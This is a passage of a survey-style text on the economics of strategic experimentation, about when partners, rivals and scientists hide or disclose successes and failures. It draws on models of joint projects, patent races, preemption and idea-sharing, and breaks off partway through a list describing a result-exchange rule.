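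Unequal information can have the opposite result. A well-informed player with a very good signal expects a high return, so she is willing to wait only if the other is likely to invest soon. The poorly informed player therefore has to invest at a faster rate. By waiting, he reveals more about his signal than she does about hers, which increases his disadvantage. In the long run, he is certain to invest if she has not, even if the investment is bad, while she becomes less and less likely to invest, although she still expects a profit. The pair may then invest too often, with the poorly informed player bearing most of the loss.

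Klein and Wagner ask whether publishing such signals would help. In their model, two drug companies decide when to launch the same kind of product. A bad product eventually causes an accident, and the company responsible pays a heavy fine. Each company would like the other to launch first, and after one does, the other may still wait to see whether an accident happens.

If both signals are public, each company delays over a range of beliefs, hoping that its rival will invest first. If signals are private, waiting also makes a company seem to have received bad news, which makes its rival less willing to invest. A company with a bad signal may therefore invest at once to hide it. Ana has a similar motive when she orders the new dish after a failure. Klein and Wagner also require that an unexpected delay count as bad news, a restriction on beliefs similar to Renault and colleagues' rules.

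Private signals don't always shorten the delay. When a company would not follow its rival immediately even after two good signals, both companies grow more pessimistic about the other's signal each day that neither invests. If investing first is still profitable when the other's signal is bad, companies with good signals invest at an increasing rate, because they have less and less to gain by waiting for the other to invest. If investing first would be unprofitable, they invest at a falling rate that approaches zero.

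Klein and Wagner prove that keeping signals private can raise the companies' combined payoff if the companies start out optimistic enough and the signals are weak. The result is limited because it requires weak signals. When signals are weak enough, both companies should invest immediately whatever the signals are, so they lose no useful information by keeping them secret. With more accurate signals, some bad news should stop an investment, and secrecy could let that investment go ahead.

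Miaomiao Dong has studied strategic experimentation in which one player starts out better informed than the other. The informed player's willingness to explore can then be a sign of good news.

Klein and Wagner conjecture that cheap talk between the companies in their model would change nothing, because each company would claim to have a good signal to make the other invest sooner. If companies could prove their signals, those with good ones would do so, and silence would reveal a bad one, as in the classic models of disclosure.

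## Joint projects: hiding progress so that partners keep working

In the games described so far, a success makes everyone keep exploring, so players hide news of failure. In a joint project, they may instead hide news of success, because someone who hears that a partner has already found the money or solved the problem may decide that little is left worth working for.

### Two founders looking for investors

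Campbell, Ederer and Spinnewijn (2014), in *Delay and Deadlines*, study two partners who share the value of a project. In one of their examples, the partners are entrepreneurs, here called Ana and Ben, raising money for a joint company. Neither can see how hard the other is working or whether the other has found an investor. Either can end the search at any time by launching the company, which otherwise launches at the deadline. Each can prove that they have found an investor, but not that they haven't.

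Both founders benefit equally from every investor, no matter who finds the investor, but the second investor adds less than the first. Suppose the first is worth $100,000 to each founder and the second $40,000. A founder who works full time finds an investor every ten weeks on average, and the effort costs that founder $7,000 a week. Each week before the launch also costs each founder $1,500 in lost business.

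The two investors have values v₁ and v₂, λ is the rate of success at full effort (here 0.1 a week), c is the cost of effort and d is the cost of delay. Campbell and colleagues assume that λv₁ − c > d and that λv₂ ≤ c. The first condition means that a founder would look for the first investor even without a partner. The second means that nobody would look for another one, because a week's search would bring in $4,000 on average and cost $7,000. A founder therefore stops working after succeeding or learning that the other has succeeded.

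The best joint plan in this example is for both to work full time until one of them finds an investor, and then to launch at once. Each would expect $57,500.

If successes are public, the founders launch at once, but they free-ride before that. Suppose Ana puts off a little work until the next moment. Ben may find an investor in the meantime, which would save her the cost of that work. But her own success may come later, which would prolong the delay. The first effect is proportional to λ × (Ben's effort) × c and the second to λ × d, so they balance when Ben's effort is d/c of full time. In the example this is 21%, or about one day in a five-day week. Both founders work at this rate until 3.7 weeks before the deadline. After that, the risk of ending up with no investor is large enough that they work full time.

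### Silence near the deadline

When successes are private, Ana can find an investor, stop working and say nothing. If Ben hasn't found anyone and is working full time, he brings in an average of $4,000 a week for her, while the delay costs her $1,500. If she told him, he would stop working.

Ben knows that she may be doing this. An investor whom he finds is worth $100,000 to him if she has found nobody, but only $40,000 if she has found one. Since the company will launch at the deadline, what matters to him is the chance φ that she will still have found nobody by then. He is willing to work if

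λ[φv₁ + (1−φ)v₂] ≥ c,

which in the example means that φ must be at least 0.5. If Ana works full time until she succeeds, φ falls to 0.5 after 6.9 weeks. With a deadline no longer than that, both founders work full time until they succeed, and neither reveals a success before the deadline. Waiting remains worthwhile for a successful founder throughout, because even after 6.9 weeks the other brings in an expected $2,000 a week.

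With a longer deadline, full-time work throughout would push φ below 0.5, and Ben would no longer want to work. The founders therefore slow down so that φ is exactly 0.5 at the deadline. The total amount of work stays the same, and enough of it must come late for a successful founder to still want to wait.

A successful founder won't wait indefinitely. At the start of the silent phase, she expects to gain $20,000, half of $40,000, by waiting until the deadline, which covers 13.3 weeks of delay at $1,500 a week. If the deadline is further away, the founders begin by acting as they would if results were public. Both work about one day a week, and the first to succeed launches at once, because a partner who works so little brings in only about $860 a week, less than the $1,500 that delay costs. If neither has succeeded by 13.3 weeks before the deadline, the silent phase begins.

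Free-riding therefore causes delay far from the deadline, when founders without an investor work too little, and silence causes delay near it, when founders with an investor keep quiet. If both have succeeded, each may wait weeks for a partner who has already stopped working. As in the three-stage game, the motive for silence disappears at the last moment, because there is no more work to influence.

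The pattern would change slightly if delay cost more than $2,000 a week. Successful founders would then become unwilling to wait while unsuccessful ones were still willing to work. Near the deadline, the successful founders would launch at random times, at a rate that stops φ from falling any further.

### Moving the deadline

The next table shows what each founder expects at the start, in thousands of dollars.

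| Deadline | Private successes | Public successes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 25.2 | 25.9 |
| 6.9 weeks | 39.6 | 30.0 |
| 10 weeks | 35.0 | 30.0 |
| 13.3 weeks or more | 30.0 | 30.0 |

Campbell and colleagues prove that the best deadline with private successes is the longest one at which both partners still work full time. A shorter deadline cuts off time when they would have worked full time, and a somewhat longer one adds delay but no work. Once the deadline exceeds 13.3 weeks, its length no longer matters, because in the first phase the gain from the partners' slow work exactly offsets the loss from waiting.

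They also prove that the best outcome with private successes is always better than the best outcome with public ones. Privacy encourages effort by making a success more valuable to the person who achieves it, who can then stop working and let the partner carry on. It also discourages effort, because the partner may already have succeeded. The first effect is stronger, so full-time work lasts for up to 6.9 weeks in the example, compared with 3.7 weeks when successes are public.

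Privacy doesn't help at every deadline. With only three weeks, the founders work full time whether or not their progress is private, so secrecy adds no effort and wastes time whenever one of them hides a success. Privacy also produces second investors, but in this example a second investor is worth less to the pair than what they give up to get one. Campbell and colleagues show that a team can produce more value on average than it should, despite the free-riding.

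A more important limit is that these comparisons cover only symmetric equilibria, in which both partners behave alike. If the deadline is very distant, there is also an equilibrium in which Ben does all the work and Ana does none. He expects $15,000 and she expects $85,000, an average of $50,000, which is more than they average under privacy with the best deadline. Campbell and colleagues note that such equilibria are worse for the pair when one person's full effort is less than the combined effort of two free-riders. In this example, one person's full effort is more than twice that combined effort. The case for privacy is therefore strongest where partners have no way to agree that one of them will do all the work.

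A longer deadline can make the project finish sooner. Suppose effort costs $5,000 a week and delay only $500. The silent phase can then last 67 weeks, so a team with a 67-week deadline always takes 67 weeks. With a two-year deadline, the team starts in the phase where the first success leads to an immediate launch, and it takes 58 weeks on average. But the company is worth less at launch, because it more often launches with a single investor. The average value to each founder falls from about $125,000 to $112,000.

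Campbell and colleagues connect their results with Parkinson's Law, the saying that work expands to fill the time available. In the first example, extra time between 6.9 and 13.3 weeks produces no extra work. They cite experiments and field studies in which people adjusted their pace to the time they had. Slower work fits the model but is weak evidence for it, since people may slow down without having any success to hide.

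Adding a third founder shortens the period of full-time work, because each founder has more reason to think that somebody has already succeeded. If a third investor would be worth nothing, the period falls from 6.9 weeks to 3.0. In that case the maximum length of the silence also falls, to 12.1 weeks, but it rises to 15.6 weeks if a third investor is worth as much as a second, because a successful founder then has two people to wait for.

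### Telling a third person

Some of the waste occurs when both founders have succeeded but neither knows that the other has. A moderator who does no fundraising could prevent this. The founders would report their successes to her in confidence, and she would launch the company once both had reported.

The founders will report to the moderator only if they expect her to wait for the second success before launching. A moderator who cares only about her own payoff, and gets the same value from the company as a founder does, will wait, because she gains $4,000 a week from the remaining founder's work and loses $1,500 by the delay. A moderator who wants the best for the pair will launch after the first report, because the second investor isn't worth the founders' effort. The founders anticipate this and tell her nothing. Campbell and colleagues conclude that a self-interested moderator can be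 better at getting people to report their progress.

Payments can also help, but a bonus for each success has mixed effects. It makes people work harder, which gives a partner who has already succeeded more reason to stay silent and wait for the others to succeed too. A reward that shrinks as the launch gets later encourages both effort and disclosure, because partners lose more by delaying. But if it shrinks too quickly, they may launch without any successes.

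### Which news discourages a partner

Ana hides her failures in the restaurant and her successes in the company because, in both cases, she wants Ben to keep going. The payoffs determine which kind of news would stop him.

Suppose a project may be impossible, and p is the probability that it is feasible. As before, the first success is worth v₁ and the second v₂. Before any success, a unit of effort brings in pλv₁ on average. A success proves that the project is feasible, so the next unit of effort brings in λv₂. News of a success therefore makes further effort less attractive if

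v₂ < p × v₁,

and more attractive if v₂ is larger than that. The comparison leaves out what a player might learn for later use, but it separates the two kinds of game. In the restaurant, every perfect plate is worth 10 to the diner who eats it, so v₁ and v₂ are equal. A success raises the average return on Ben's next order from 1.2 to 2, at a cost of 1. In the company, the founders know that investors exist, so p is 1. A success lowers the return on a week's work from $10,000 to $4,000, at a cost of $7,000.

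To have a reason to hide a success, Ana must also benefit from Ben's further effort. In the restaurant, she benefits only while she is unsure about the dish, so after a success she doesn't mind whether he knows. In the company, she still gains from a second investor after finding the first. If she has found nobody, she would like to tell Ben, because the news would keep him working. But she can't prove it, and she would say the same thing if she had found an investor.

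Curello (2021) draws a similar contrast in *Incentives for Collective Innovation*. In bandit games, good news makes players better off and makes the risky arm more attractive, so players have no reason to hide it. In many games about shared goods, progress also makes everyone better off, but it weakens their motive to contribute more.

### When nobody can hide a success

Alessandro Bonatti and Johannes Hörner study an uncertain project in *Collaborating* (2011). Partners cannot see one another's effort, but the first success completes the project and everyone sees it. In the condition above, v₂ is zero. A success would always stop the others from working, but nobody can keep one secret, so free-riding is the only source of delay.

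The reasoning about postponed work applies here too, except that the cost of delay comes from discounting. Let v be the value of success to each of two partners and r the discount rate. By putting off a unit of work, Ana may save its cost c if Ben succeeds first, which happens at the rate pλ times his effort. She also postpones an expected net gain of pλv − c, which costs her r times that amount. The two effects balance when Ben's effort is

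r × [v/c − 1/(pλ)].

As the partners keep failing, p falls and they work less. Their effort approaches zero as p approaches the myopic cut-off, c/(λv). But they become pessimistic more slowly as they work less, so p never reaches the cut-off and they never stop working entirely.

A deadline helps because it stops partners from leaving the work until later. Campbell and colleagues explain that partners in Bonatti and Hörner's model learn too slowly whether the project is feasible, and that a deadline makes them work harder and find out sooner. In Campbell and colleagues' own model, where the project is certain to be feasible, a deadline helps only when partners can hide their successes; if successes are public, it cannot improve on the distant-deadline outcome.

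Better monitoring of effort may not help in Bonatti and Hörner's model. Suppose partners could see how much each of them worked and based their own effort only on their common belief about the project. If Ana slacked, Ben would blame the lack of success partly on her slacking. He would stay more optimistic and work harder later, which would reward her for slacking. When he can't see her effort, he assumes that she worked as expected and becomes discouraged, so she gains less by slacking.

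### Small improvements that hurt everyone

The founders' successes are all of the same kind. Curello studies what happens when discoveries can be large or small and people cannot use a technology while they are improving it. The December 2021 version of the paper contains the results on harmful improvements, on discarding them and on refining them in secret. Curello (2024) is a later version with the same title.

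In the simplest case, n firms share a technology of quality x. Each firm divides its time between using the technology and improving it. A firm that spends a share a of its time on improvement earns (1−a)x and makes improvements at the rate λa. Improvements are random in size, with mean μ, and every firm benefits from each one. Time is scaled so that the discount rate is 1, so a technology of quality x is worth x to a firm that uses it forever.

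The better a firm's technology, the more the firm gives up by spending time on research instead of using that technology. A firm that considers only its own payoff gives up x for an expected gain of λμ, so it stops research when x reaches λμ. For the group as a whole, research is worthwhile until x reaches nλμ. If all firms must disclose their improvements, the game has only one strongly symmetric equilibrium, meaning one in which all firms follow the same strategy after every history. In that equilibrium, research stops at λμ, however many firms there are.

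One of Curello's examples has five firms and λ = 10. One improvement in a hundred has size 5, and the rest have an average size of 0.01. Research stops at a quality of about 0.6, although the group would gain by continuing until quality reached about 3. The table is derived from Curello's formulas.

| Quality of the technology | Share of time spent on research | Expected payoff per firm |
|---|---|---|
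| 0.2 | 92% | 0.93 |
| 0.3 | 36% | 0.73 |
| 0.4 | 13% | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 3% | 0.56 |
| 0.6 | 0% | 0.60 |

A series of small improvements that takes the quality from 0.2 to 0.5 lowers every firm's expected payoff by about 40%. At these qualities, each firm is indifferent between using the technology and improving it, so an hour of its own research is worth x to it. An hour of another firm's research is worth the same, because all firms share the results. The expected payoff is therefore x[1 + (n−1)a], the value of using the technology plus the value of the other four firms' research. A slightly better technology raises x but can reduce a by much more, so the firms gain a minor improvement and lose much of their chance of a major one.

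Improvements are never harmful on average, because large ones make up for the small ones that leave firms worse off. Curello shows that this harm arises only if improvements vary in size and the cost of research rises with quality. The harm also tends to be worse in large groups. If improvements are rare enough (λ below 1) and the group is large enough, every improvement except the last makes all firms worse off.

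### Throwing improvements away

When each firm chooses its own effort, the group is better off if firms can look at a new improvement and discard it. Discarding would be pointless if firms could agree to keep working, because any improvement makes the technology more useful.

Curello proves that the game with this option again has a single strongly symmetric equilibrium, apart from ties. In it, effort and expected payoffs at every quality are at least as high as when firms must disclose everything. Expected payoffs at the start are strictly higher if disclosure would risk harmful improvements.

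A firm discards an improvement when adopting it would lower the firm's own expected payoff. Since all firms are alike, adoption would lower the others' payoffs too, so discarding it is in every firm's interest. Firms also have more to gain from research now because they know that nobody will adopt a harmful improvement later.

The effect is large in a variant of the example where small improvements are even smaller and more frequent. Firms discard these improvements and wait for a large one whenever the quality is between about 0.36 and 0.49. At a quality of 0.4, discarding them raises the share of time spent on research from 12% to 62% and the expected payoff from 0.59 to 1.40.

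### Refining improvements in secret

Firms are more likely to keep a useful discovery secret and build on it than to destroy it. Curello models this by giving each firm a private version of the technology, which it can improve in secret. The firm can disclose all or part of its progress later, but it can't profit from an improvement until disclosing it.

When firms have this option and improvements can be arbitrarily small, full and immediate disclosure is no longer a symmetric equilibrium, unless the technology is already so good that nobody would do any research. Firms may hide even improvements they would not discard, because they can still build on a hidden improvement.

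Curello constructs an equilibrium in which each firm works in secret until its private version reaches a threshold quality, which can change over time but always lies between λμ and nλμ. The first firm to reach the threshold discloses everything, all firms adopt its version, and research stops.

Secrecy reverses the usual pattern of effort. While nobody discloses anything, the quality of the technology in use and the cost of research stay the same. A firm that has made progress is closer to the threshold, so it has more reason to work. The others don't slow down, because they can't see its progress.

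Hiding progress also keeps firms using the old technology while better ones exist, and it leads them to duplicate each other's work, because improvements by different firms don't add up. If one firm has raised its private version by 0.3 and another discloses an improvement of 0.5, the total gain is 0.5, and the first firm's work is wasted. In the founders' project, by contrast, two hidden investors are both worth something at the launch. Hiding an improvement, unlike discarding one, may also be against the other firms' interests. When a firm is just short of the threshold, the others would be better off if it disclosed what it had.

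Curello nevertheless proves that this equilibrium can give firms a higher expected payoff than forced disclosure. The theorem requires that the starting quality x₀ be below λμ, that arbitrarily small improvements be possible, and that there be enough firms. It also requires x₀ to be less than λ times the average amount by which one improvement would lift the quality above λμ, counting improvements that fall short as zero. In other words, the chance of a single improvement large enough to end the research must by itself justify giving up the use of the present technology. In the five-firm example with the table above, this last condition holds for starting qualities below about 0.49. The theorem gives no minimum number of firms, so it doesn't establish that five would gain. When its conditions fail, secrecy may leave firms worse off.

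The result on discarding improvements is more secure than the one on secrecy, because it applies to the only strongly symmetric equilibrium of its game. The equilibrium with secrecy depends on punishing firms that disclose too early. If a firm reveals a small improvement, the others assume that it is hiding a much larger one. They then stop working and never disclose anything, expecting that firm to reveal the rest soon.

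Curello notes that this belief fails a standard test, the Intuitive Criterion, which rules out attributing an unexpected move to a player who could only lose by making it. A firm with a large hidden improvement would do better to disclose all of it than to reveal a small part. The silent plan in the restaurant game has a similar weakness, since Ben has to take Ana's pause as proof of a success. Curello doubts that any equilibrium with the same pattern of disclosure would pass the test, but suggests that there may be better equilibria in which firms disclose in several steps and build on each other's work.

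## Rivals: hiding discoveries that competitors could use

Founders who share a company both gain when either of them finds an investor. If Ana and Ben instead run competing firms, Ben can use Ana's discoveries to take business from her. Disclosure then hurts her directly, and in the three-stage game even a tiny loss from disclosing was enough to keep her silent. Yet rivals sometimes disclose their discoveries, because a firm may be able to sell what it has found or discourage a competitor by showing how far ahead it is.

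### Selling a discovery or hiding it

In *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, Kim and Poggi (2025) study two firms racing to develop a product such as a vaccine. The first to finish wins a fixed prize and the other gets nothing. Each firm can develop the product with existing technology or first look for a new technology that would make development much faster. For Covid-19 vaccines, the existing technology was the viral vector that Oxford and AstraZeneca used, and the new one was messenger RNA.

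Suppose a firm needs six years on average to finish with the old technology. Finding the new one takes three years on average, and finishing with it takes one more. The new route is therefore two years shorter, and a firm without competitors would choose it. In a race, the choice also depends on how soon the rival is likely to finish. Let λ_L and λ_H be the yearly rates at which a firm finishes with the old and the new technology (1/6 and 1 here), and μ the rate at which it finds the new one (1/3). A firm should look for the new technology if its rival finishes at a rate below

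λ* = μλ_H × (1/λ_L − 1/μ − 1/λ_H).

In the example λ* is 2/3, so the rival needs 18 months on average. At first both firms look for the new technology. Once Ana has it, she needs only a year on average to finish. If Ben knows this, he should stop searching and use the old technology, which gives him a 1/7 chance of winning. If he kept searching, his chance would be 1/8, because he would have a 1/4 chance of finding the new technology before she finished and then an even chance of beating her.

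Ana can patent the technology and offer Ben a licence. The licence would give him an even chance of winning, and she can charge him for the improvement. But he can refuse and use the old technology, so she has to leave him with the value of the 1/7 chance it gives him. She keeps the equivalent of 6/7 of the prize. Two firms with the fast technology also finish sooner than one, which saves both of them money, and she collects the saving through her fee.

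Her other option is to say nothing. Ben then keeps looking for a technology she already has, and his chance of winning is only 1/8. She can then expect 7/8 of the prize, slightly more than 6/7, but the race lasts longer. If each firm spends $1 million a year, Ana does better by patenting when the prize is below $41 million and by hiding the technology when it is above. A larger prize raises the value of misleading Ben but not the saving from a shorter race.

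These figures assume a prior-use defence, a rule that lets Ana go on using her technology if Ben later finds and patents it. Without it, Ben could make her pay for a licence, and hiding the technology would be worth about 79% of a very large prize, compared with 86% for patenting it. In this example, the firms always patent and license if the defence succeeds no more than 80% of the time. If it always succeeds and the prize exceeds $41 million, both keep their discoveries secret. Kim and Poggi find that between these extremes there can be cases where neither pattern is an equilibrium, and they expect firms in those cases to patent only some of the time.

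Secrecy lengthens the race from an average of 24 months to 28.5. Ana hides the technology to misdirect Ben's work, but his misdirected work accounts for only about a week of the delay. The rest arises because he does not have the technology. If he knew about her discovery but could not use it, the race would take almost as long.

Kim and Poggi conclude that increasing the reward for winning, such as through longer exclusivity, can slow innovation by discouraging firms from sharing what they find along the way. The model assumes that firms must apply for a patent immediately or not at all, so it explains whether firms disclose but not when.

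### Showing a rival that you are ahead

*Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (Kocourek, 2021) analyses a race between two firms, each of which needs two breakthroughs to win a patent. A firm that has made its first breakthrough can prove it without giving away any technology, for instance by releasing a video of a working prototype, but a firm that has not made one cannot prove that it hasn't. Both firms choose at every moment how hard to work, and each extra unit of effort costs more than the last.

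If Ben has not had a first breakthrough, he would learn from Ana's announcement that he is behind, and he would work less because he is less likely to win. If he has had one, he would learn that they are level and work harder. How much his effort changes depends on the difficulty of the research, which combines the cost of effort, the value of the patent and the firms' impatience. In one fairly difficult case, when all progress is public, Kocourek's equations imply that a firm without a breakthrough cuts its effort by 29% when its rival gets ahead, and that a firm with one raises its effort by 36% when its rival catches up.

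Ana would therefore like to tell Ben if he is behind, but not if he is level with her. She can't see which is true. Let p be her probability that he has had a first breakthrough, given that he has not yet won. If neither firm has announced anything, and neither is expected to, p changes at the rate

(1−p)(e₀ − p·e₁),

where e₀ is the effort of a firm without a breakthrough and e₁ that of a firm with one. At the start p is zero. It rises as Ben has more time to succeed, but it never reaches 1, because a rival who succeeded long ago would probably have won by now. As p rises, an announcement becomes more likely to spur Ben on than to discourage him.

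Announcing also puts Ana at a disadvantage later, because Ben would know she had succeeded but she wouldn't know whether he had. Kocourek proves that once one firm has announced a success, the other never announces its own, because the news would only make the first firm work harder.

If the research is difficult enough, firms announce a breakthrough at once, since the rival is likely to stay behind for a long time. A silent firm has therefore had no breakthrough, so p stays at zero and the reason to announce does not weaken. If the research is easy, firms never announce. At intermediate difficulty, each firm announces a new breakthrough with a probability that falls over time and reaches zero at a certain date. Each prefers the other to announce first, as in a war of attrition.

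In Kocourek's model, whether firms in the race announce depends on what a firm with no competitors could expect to earn if it started from scratch. They announce at once if that sum is less than 26.3% of the patent's value, and never if it is more than 34.8%. These limits come from numerical solutions, not proofs. By the same calculations, firms do at least as well when they can choose whether to announce as when they have to announce or are unable to, but the differences are about 1% or less.

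In a patent race, the firms keep working until one of them wins, so there is no last stage like the one in the three-stage game, when Ana can safely speak. A firm that does not announce its first breakthrough early has less and less reason to do so later.

### Publishing before a rival does

Researchers often disclose a result to claim credit for it. If they wait, they may find something better, but someone else may publish first and take the credit, which economists call preemption. Hugo Hopenhayn and Francesco Squintani study this choice in *Preemption Games with Private Information* (2011). In their model, two players receive improvements at random times, and either can end the game by claiming what they have accumulated so far. Hoppe-Wewetzer, Katsenos and Ozdenoren explain in *The Effects of Rivalry on Scientific Progress under Public vs Private Learning* (2023) that players tend to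 wait longer when their progress is private because they are less afraid of preemption. A player who could see that a rival had something worth claiming might have to claim her own result at once.

In Hopenhayn and Squintani's game, the players know from the start how likely improvements of each size are. Hoppe-Wewetzer and colleagues make the players unsure whether there is anything important to find, and this can reverse the effect of secrecy.

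In their model, two scientists each run one experiment per round. An experiment gives a result with probability r and otherwise fails. If a major discovery is possible, each result is major with probability q and minor otherwise. If it is not possible, every result is minor. The first to publish gets the value of their best result, and the other gets nothing. If both publish at once, the scientist with the better result wins, and if their results are equal, each has an equal chance of winning.

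Suppose there are two rounds, a major discovery is possible with probability 0.6, r = 0.2 and q = 0.5. A major result is worth 8 and a minor one 1, and a payoff in the second round counts for 0.9 of its size. After the first round, Ana has a minor result. If she publishes now and Ben does not, she earns 1. The next table shows what she can expect if both go on to the second round, given that Ben has no major result.

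| What Ana knows about Ben's first experiment | Her belief that a major discovery is possible | Her expected payoff from going on |
|---|---|---|
| It failed | 0.43 | 1.05 |
| It gave a minor result | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| She did not see the outcome | 0.40 | 0.98 |

When results are public and Ana has a minor result, she continues if Ben's experiment failed and publishes if he has a minor result too. When results are private, she thinks there is only a 16% chance that he has a minor result, but that is enough to make her publish at once. Ben does the same in her position. So there is a 22% chance that the scientists would run a second round if results were public but stop after the first if they were private.

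This happens because Ana worries that Ben has a minor result she cannot see. Such a result would be evidence that no major discovery is possible, and Ben might publish it before she publishes hers. Seeing that his experiment failed removes both worries. If experiments never failed, secrecy would make no difference, because each scientist would always know how many results the other had.

Hoppe-Wewetzer and colleagues find that public results tend to produce more exploration when a major discovery is unlikely to be possible, when it is rare even if possible, and when experiments often fail. They prove this completely for two rounds and extend it to longer games for part of the range. Private results can produce more exploration when experiments usually give results and a major discovery is likely to be possible, but the extra exploration doesn't always benefit the players. In one of their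 examples, two scientists who each have a minor result keep experimenting without knowing about the other's result, although they would stop if they were cooperating.

The ranking is different in Heidhues and colleagues' restaurant game, where private results can lead to more exploration. In that game, nobody can take anything from Ana by stopping first, and Ben may be hiding a success. In the scientists' game, neither player can skip an experiment while the game continues, so there is no free-riding for secrecy to prevent. A scientist with a major result publishes it at once, so any result Ben is hiding is minor. The scientists also can't rely on an agreement to stay silent until a set date, since either could break it by publishing and leave the other with nothing.

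Hoppe-Wewetzer and colleagues argue that science resembles the conditions in which public results do better, because experiments often fail and landmark papers are rare. This is plausible, but we can't tell from the rarity of landmark papers alone how hopeful researchers are when they start a project.

### Trading ideas with a competitor

Competitors sometimes share useful information without payment. Ganglmair, Holcomb and Myung (2019), in *Expectations of Reciprocity when Competitors Share Information*, cite evidence from steel mills, academic research and investment funds, where people seem to share information because they expect some in return. The paper tests a model in which two rivals take turns building on each other's ideas.

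In the version for the experiment, each firm has customers who would pay 400 in total for its product. Production costs are also 400 at first, and each idea cuts the remaining costs by a quarter. The firms compete for 3/8 of their customers, and a firm profits from those customers only if its costs are lower than its rival's. Ana has the first idea. If she keeps it to herself, she earns 100. If she shares it and gets nothing back, she earns 62.5, because she no longer profits from the customers they compete for.

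But Ben may be able to improve on her idea and share the improvement, and she may then be able to improve on his. The exchange continues until one of them has no new idea or decides to keep one. If each has a 90% chance of finding the next improvement and both always share, Ana can expect to earn 192. If the chance is 50%, she can expect exactly 100, the same as if she kept quiet. When both firms are equally able, sharing can be an equilibrium if

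pβ ≥ θ,

where p is the chance of finding an improvement, β is the fraction of costs that remains after each idea (3/4) and θ is the fraction of customers for whom the firms compete (3/8). There is also an equilibrium in which neither ever shares, since Ana gains nothing by sharing with someone who will not reply.

Sharing is possible because each improvement builds on the previous idea. If Ben could find the next improvement without hearing Ana's idea, she could keep her idea to herself and still benefit from his.

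For the same reason, a firm becomes less willing to bring in a third party as its ideas accumulate. Suppose Ben has finished his exchange with Ana and is thinking of approaching Carla, who competes with him for another 3/8 of his customers and has heard none of the ideas. To get an improvement from her, he has to tell her everything he knows. With a 90% chance of each improvement, approaching her is worthwhile if he has one or two ideas, but not if he has three or more. The most valuable knowledge therefore tends to stay with the few firms that developed it.

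In theory, the exchange would collapse if the players knew which round was last. A player with a new idea in that round would keep it, because she could not receive a reply. Her rival can foresee this, so he has no reason to share in the round before. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so nobody would share even the first idea. In the three-stage game, however, Ana can report at the last stage because doing so gives up no advantage over a competitor.

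The exchange of ideas is a form of centipede game, in which two players take turns deciding whether to stop and take a gain or let the total grow. In theory, when the last round is known, players reason back from it and always stop at the first move. Real people don't reason all the way back. Ganglmair and colleagues note that in earlier experiments with a known last round, players stopped at the first move in only about 1% to 4% of games.

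In their own experiment, players did not know which round would be the last. The 100 participants at the University of Texas at Dallas played fund managers who could share investment ideas, and they faced a new opponent in each game. The four treatments differed in the players' chances of finding the next idea. The table's second column shows the first player's expected earnings if both players always shared. Keeping the first idea earned 100 in every treatment.

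| Chance of a new idea (first player / second player) | Expected payoff if both always share | First players who shared their first idea | Their average estimate that the other would share back | Average number of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 90% | 192 | 89% | 77% | 5.6 |
| 50% / 90% | 140 | 81% | 62% | 2.6 |
| 90% / 50% | 115 | 63% | 49% | 1.7 |
| 50% / 50% | 100 | 59% | 56% | 1.4 |

As predicted, people tended to share more when they had more to gain, although the difference between the last two rows is not statistically significant. They also shared more than the model can explain. In the last row, first players could break even by sharing only if the other player was certain to share back. They put the chance of that at 56% on average, yet most of them shared.

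Ganglmair and colleagues conclude that a rival's expected willingness to reply matters more than the rival's ability. First players were 5.6 percentage points more likely to share when their estimate of that willingness was ten points higher, while a ten-point increase in the rival's ability raised sharing by only 3.5 points. But the experimenters set the players' abilities and only asked about their expectations, and people who intend to share may simply expect others to do the same. Consistent with this, players who had kept an idea in an earlier game were 26 points less likely to share in a later one. Each treatment also ran in a single session, so differences between the groups of participants could have affected the comparison.

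### Letting rivals build on a discovery

When a discovery leads to others, the law can reserve the follow-up work for the discoverer or leave it open to everyone. Lampert, Meir and Teodorescu (2025), in *To Stand on the Shoulders of Giants*, compare these policies in a laboratory treasure hunt with 154 participants, 120 playing in groups of four and 34 playing alone.

The players searched a board of hexagons, 5% of which hid a treasure, in clusters of three. The first treasure found in a cluster was worth 320, and the other two were worth 80 each. In every round, each player learned that round's cost of a search, between 5 and 35, and decided whether to search. Everyone saw where the others had found treasure, but not where they had searched and found nothing.

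With protection, the player who found the first treasure in a cluster had the exclusive right to search around it, while without protection anyone could. Fifteen groups played under each rule, each for four sessions of 50 rounds, and the players didn't know in advance how common treasures were.

Protection should encourage the search for first treasures by making them more valuable to the finder, but it should reduce the search for later ones, because a lone finder can wait for rounds when searching is cheap. The table compares the participants with simulated players who knew the odds and chose the best limit on what to pay for a search.

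| | Protection | No protection |
|---|---|---|
| **First treasures:** limit for simulated players | 20 | 15 |
| Median limit for participants | 22 | 19 |
| How often participants searched | 60% | 53% |
| **Later treasures:** limit for simulated players | 20 | 25 |
| Median limit for participants | 26 | 29 |
| How often participants searched | 78% | 90% |
| **All treasures:** searches for each one found | 7.0 | 8.4 |

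Protection clearly reduced the search for later treasures, but its effect on the search for first treasures was not statistically significant. Lampert and colleagues attribute this to people giving too little weight to rare events when they learn from experience. Most searches for a first treasure fail, so a larger reward for the few that succeed may have little influence. In support of this, people who played alone searched about equally often whether a first treasure was worth 320 or 260. But the difference was in the predicted direction, and with only 15 groups under each rule, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

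Protection also stopped players from duplicating each other's work. Without it, several people often searched around the same treasure, although only two more were left to find. Lampert and colleagues suggest that sharing information about failed searches could prevent some of this waste without giving anyone exclusive rights.

Players also searched more right after someone else had found a treasure. In Kocourek's race, by contrast, news of a rival's success discourages a firm that is behind. This may be because the firms compete for a single patent, whereas a treasure on the board suggests there are others to find.

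Players in this experiment could not hide a treasure, so it tests what rivals do with a discovery they know about, not whether they would reveal one. Lampert and colleagues also excluded the last 12 rounds of every session from their analysis to avoid endgame effects, so their results cannot show whether people explore less, or use others' discoveries more, as the end approaches.

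## Rules and payments that change when information is shared

In the treasure hunt, the experimenters decided who could build on a discovery after everyone had seen it. A group or a designer can also decide earlier who receives a result, when, and what they pay for it.

### Exchanging results every round

The silent plan in the restaurant game stops free-riding by postponing all reports until an agreed date. Barnea and colleagues design a rule under which players report in every round, but only to those who have done their share.

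In the model, m players choose among K arms for T rounds and do not discount the future. Players cannot see each other's choices or results, but each can either keep their own private or reveal them with proof. They cannot pay one another or sign contracts. A joint plan assigns an arm to each group member based on everything the group has learned so far, and each player also knows the best way to play alone. Each round has five steps.

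1. Each member compares what she expects from staying in the group with what she expects from playing alone. If staying is not strictly better, she leaves for good, and from then on she neither shares nor receives anything.
2. The remaining members use the arms that the plan assigns to them.
3. They show each other which arms they used. The others exclude anyone who used a different arm or shows nothing.
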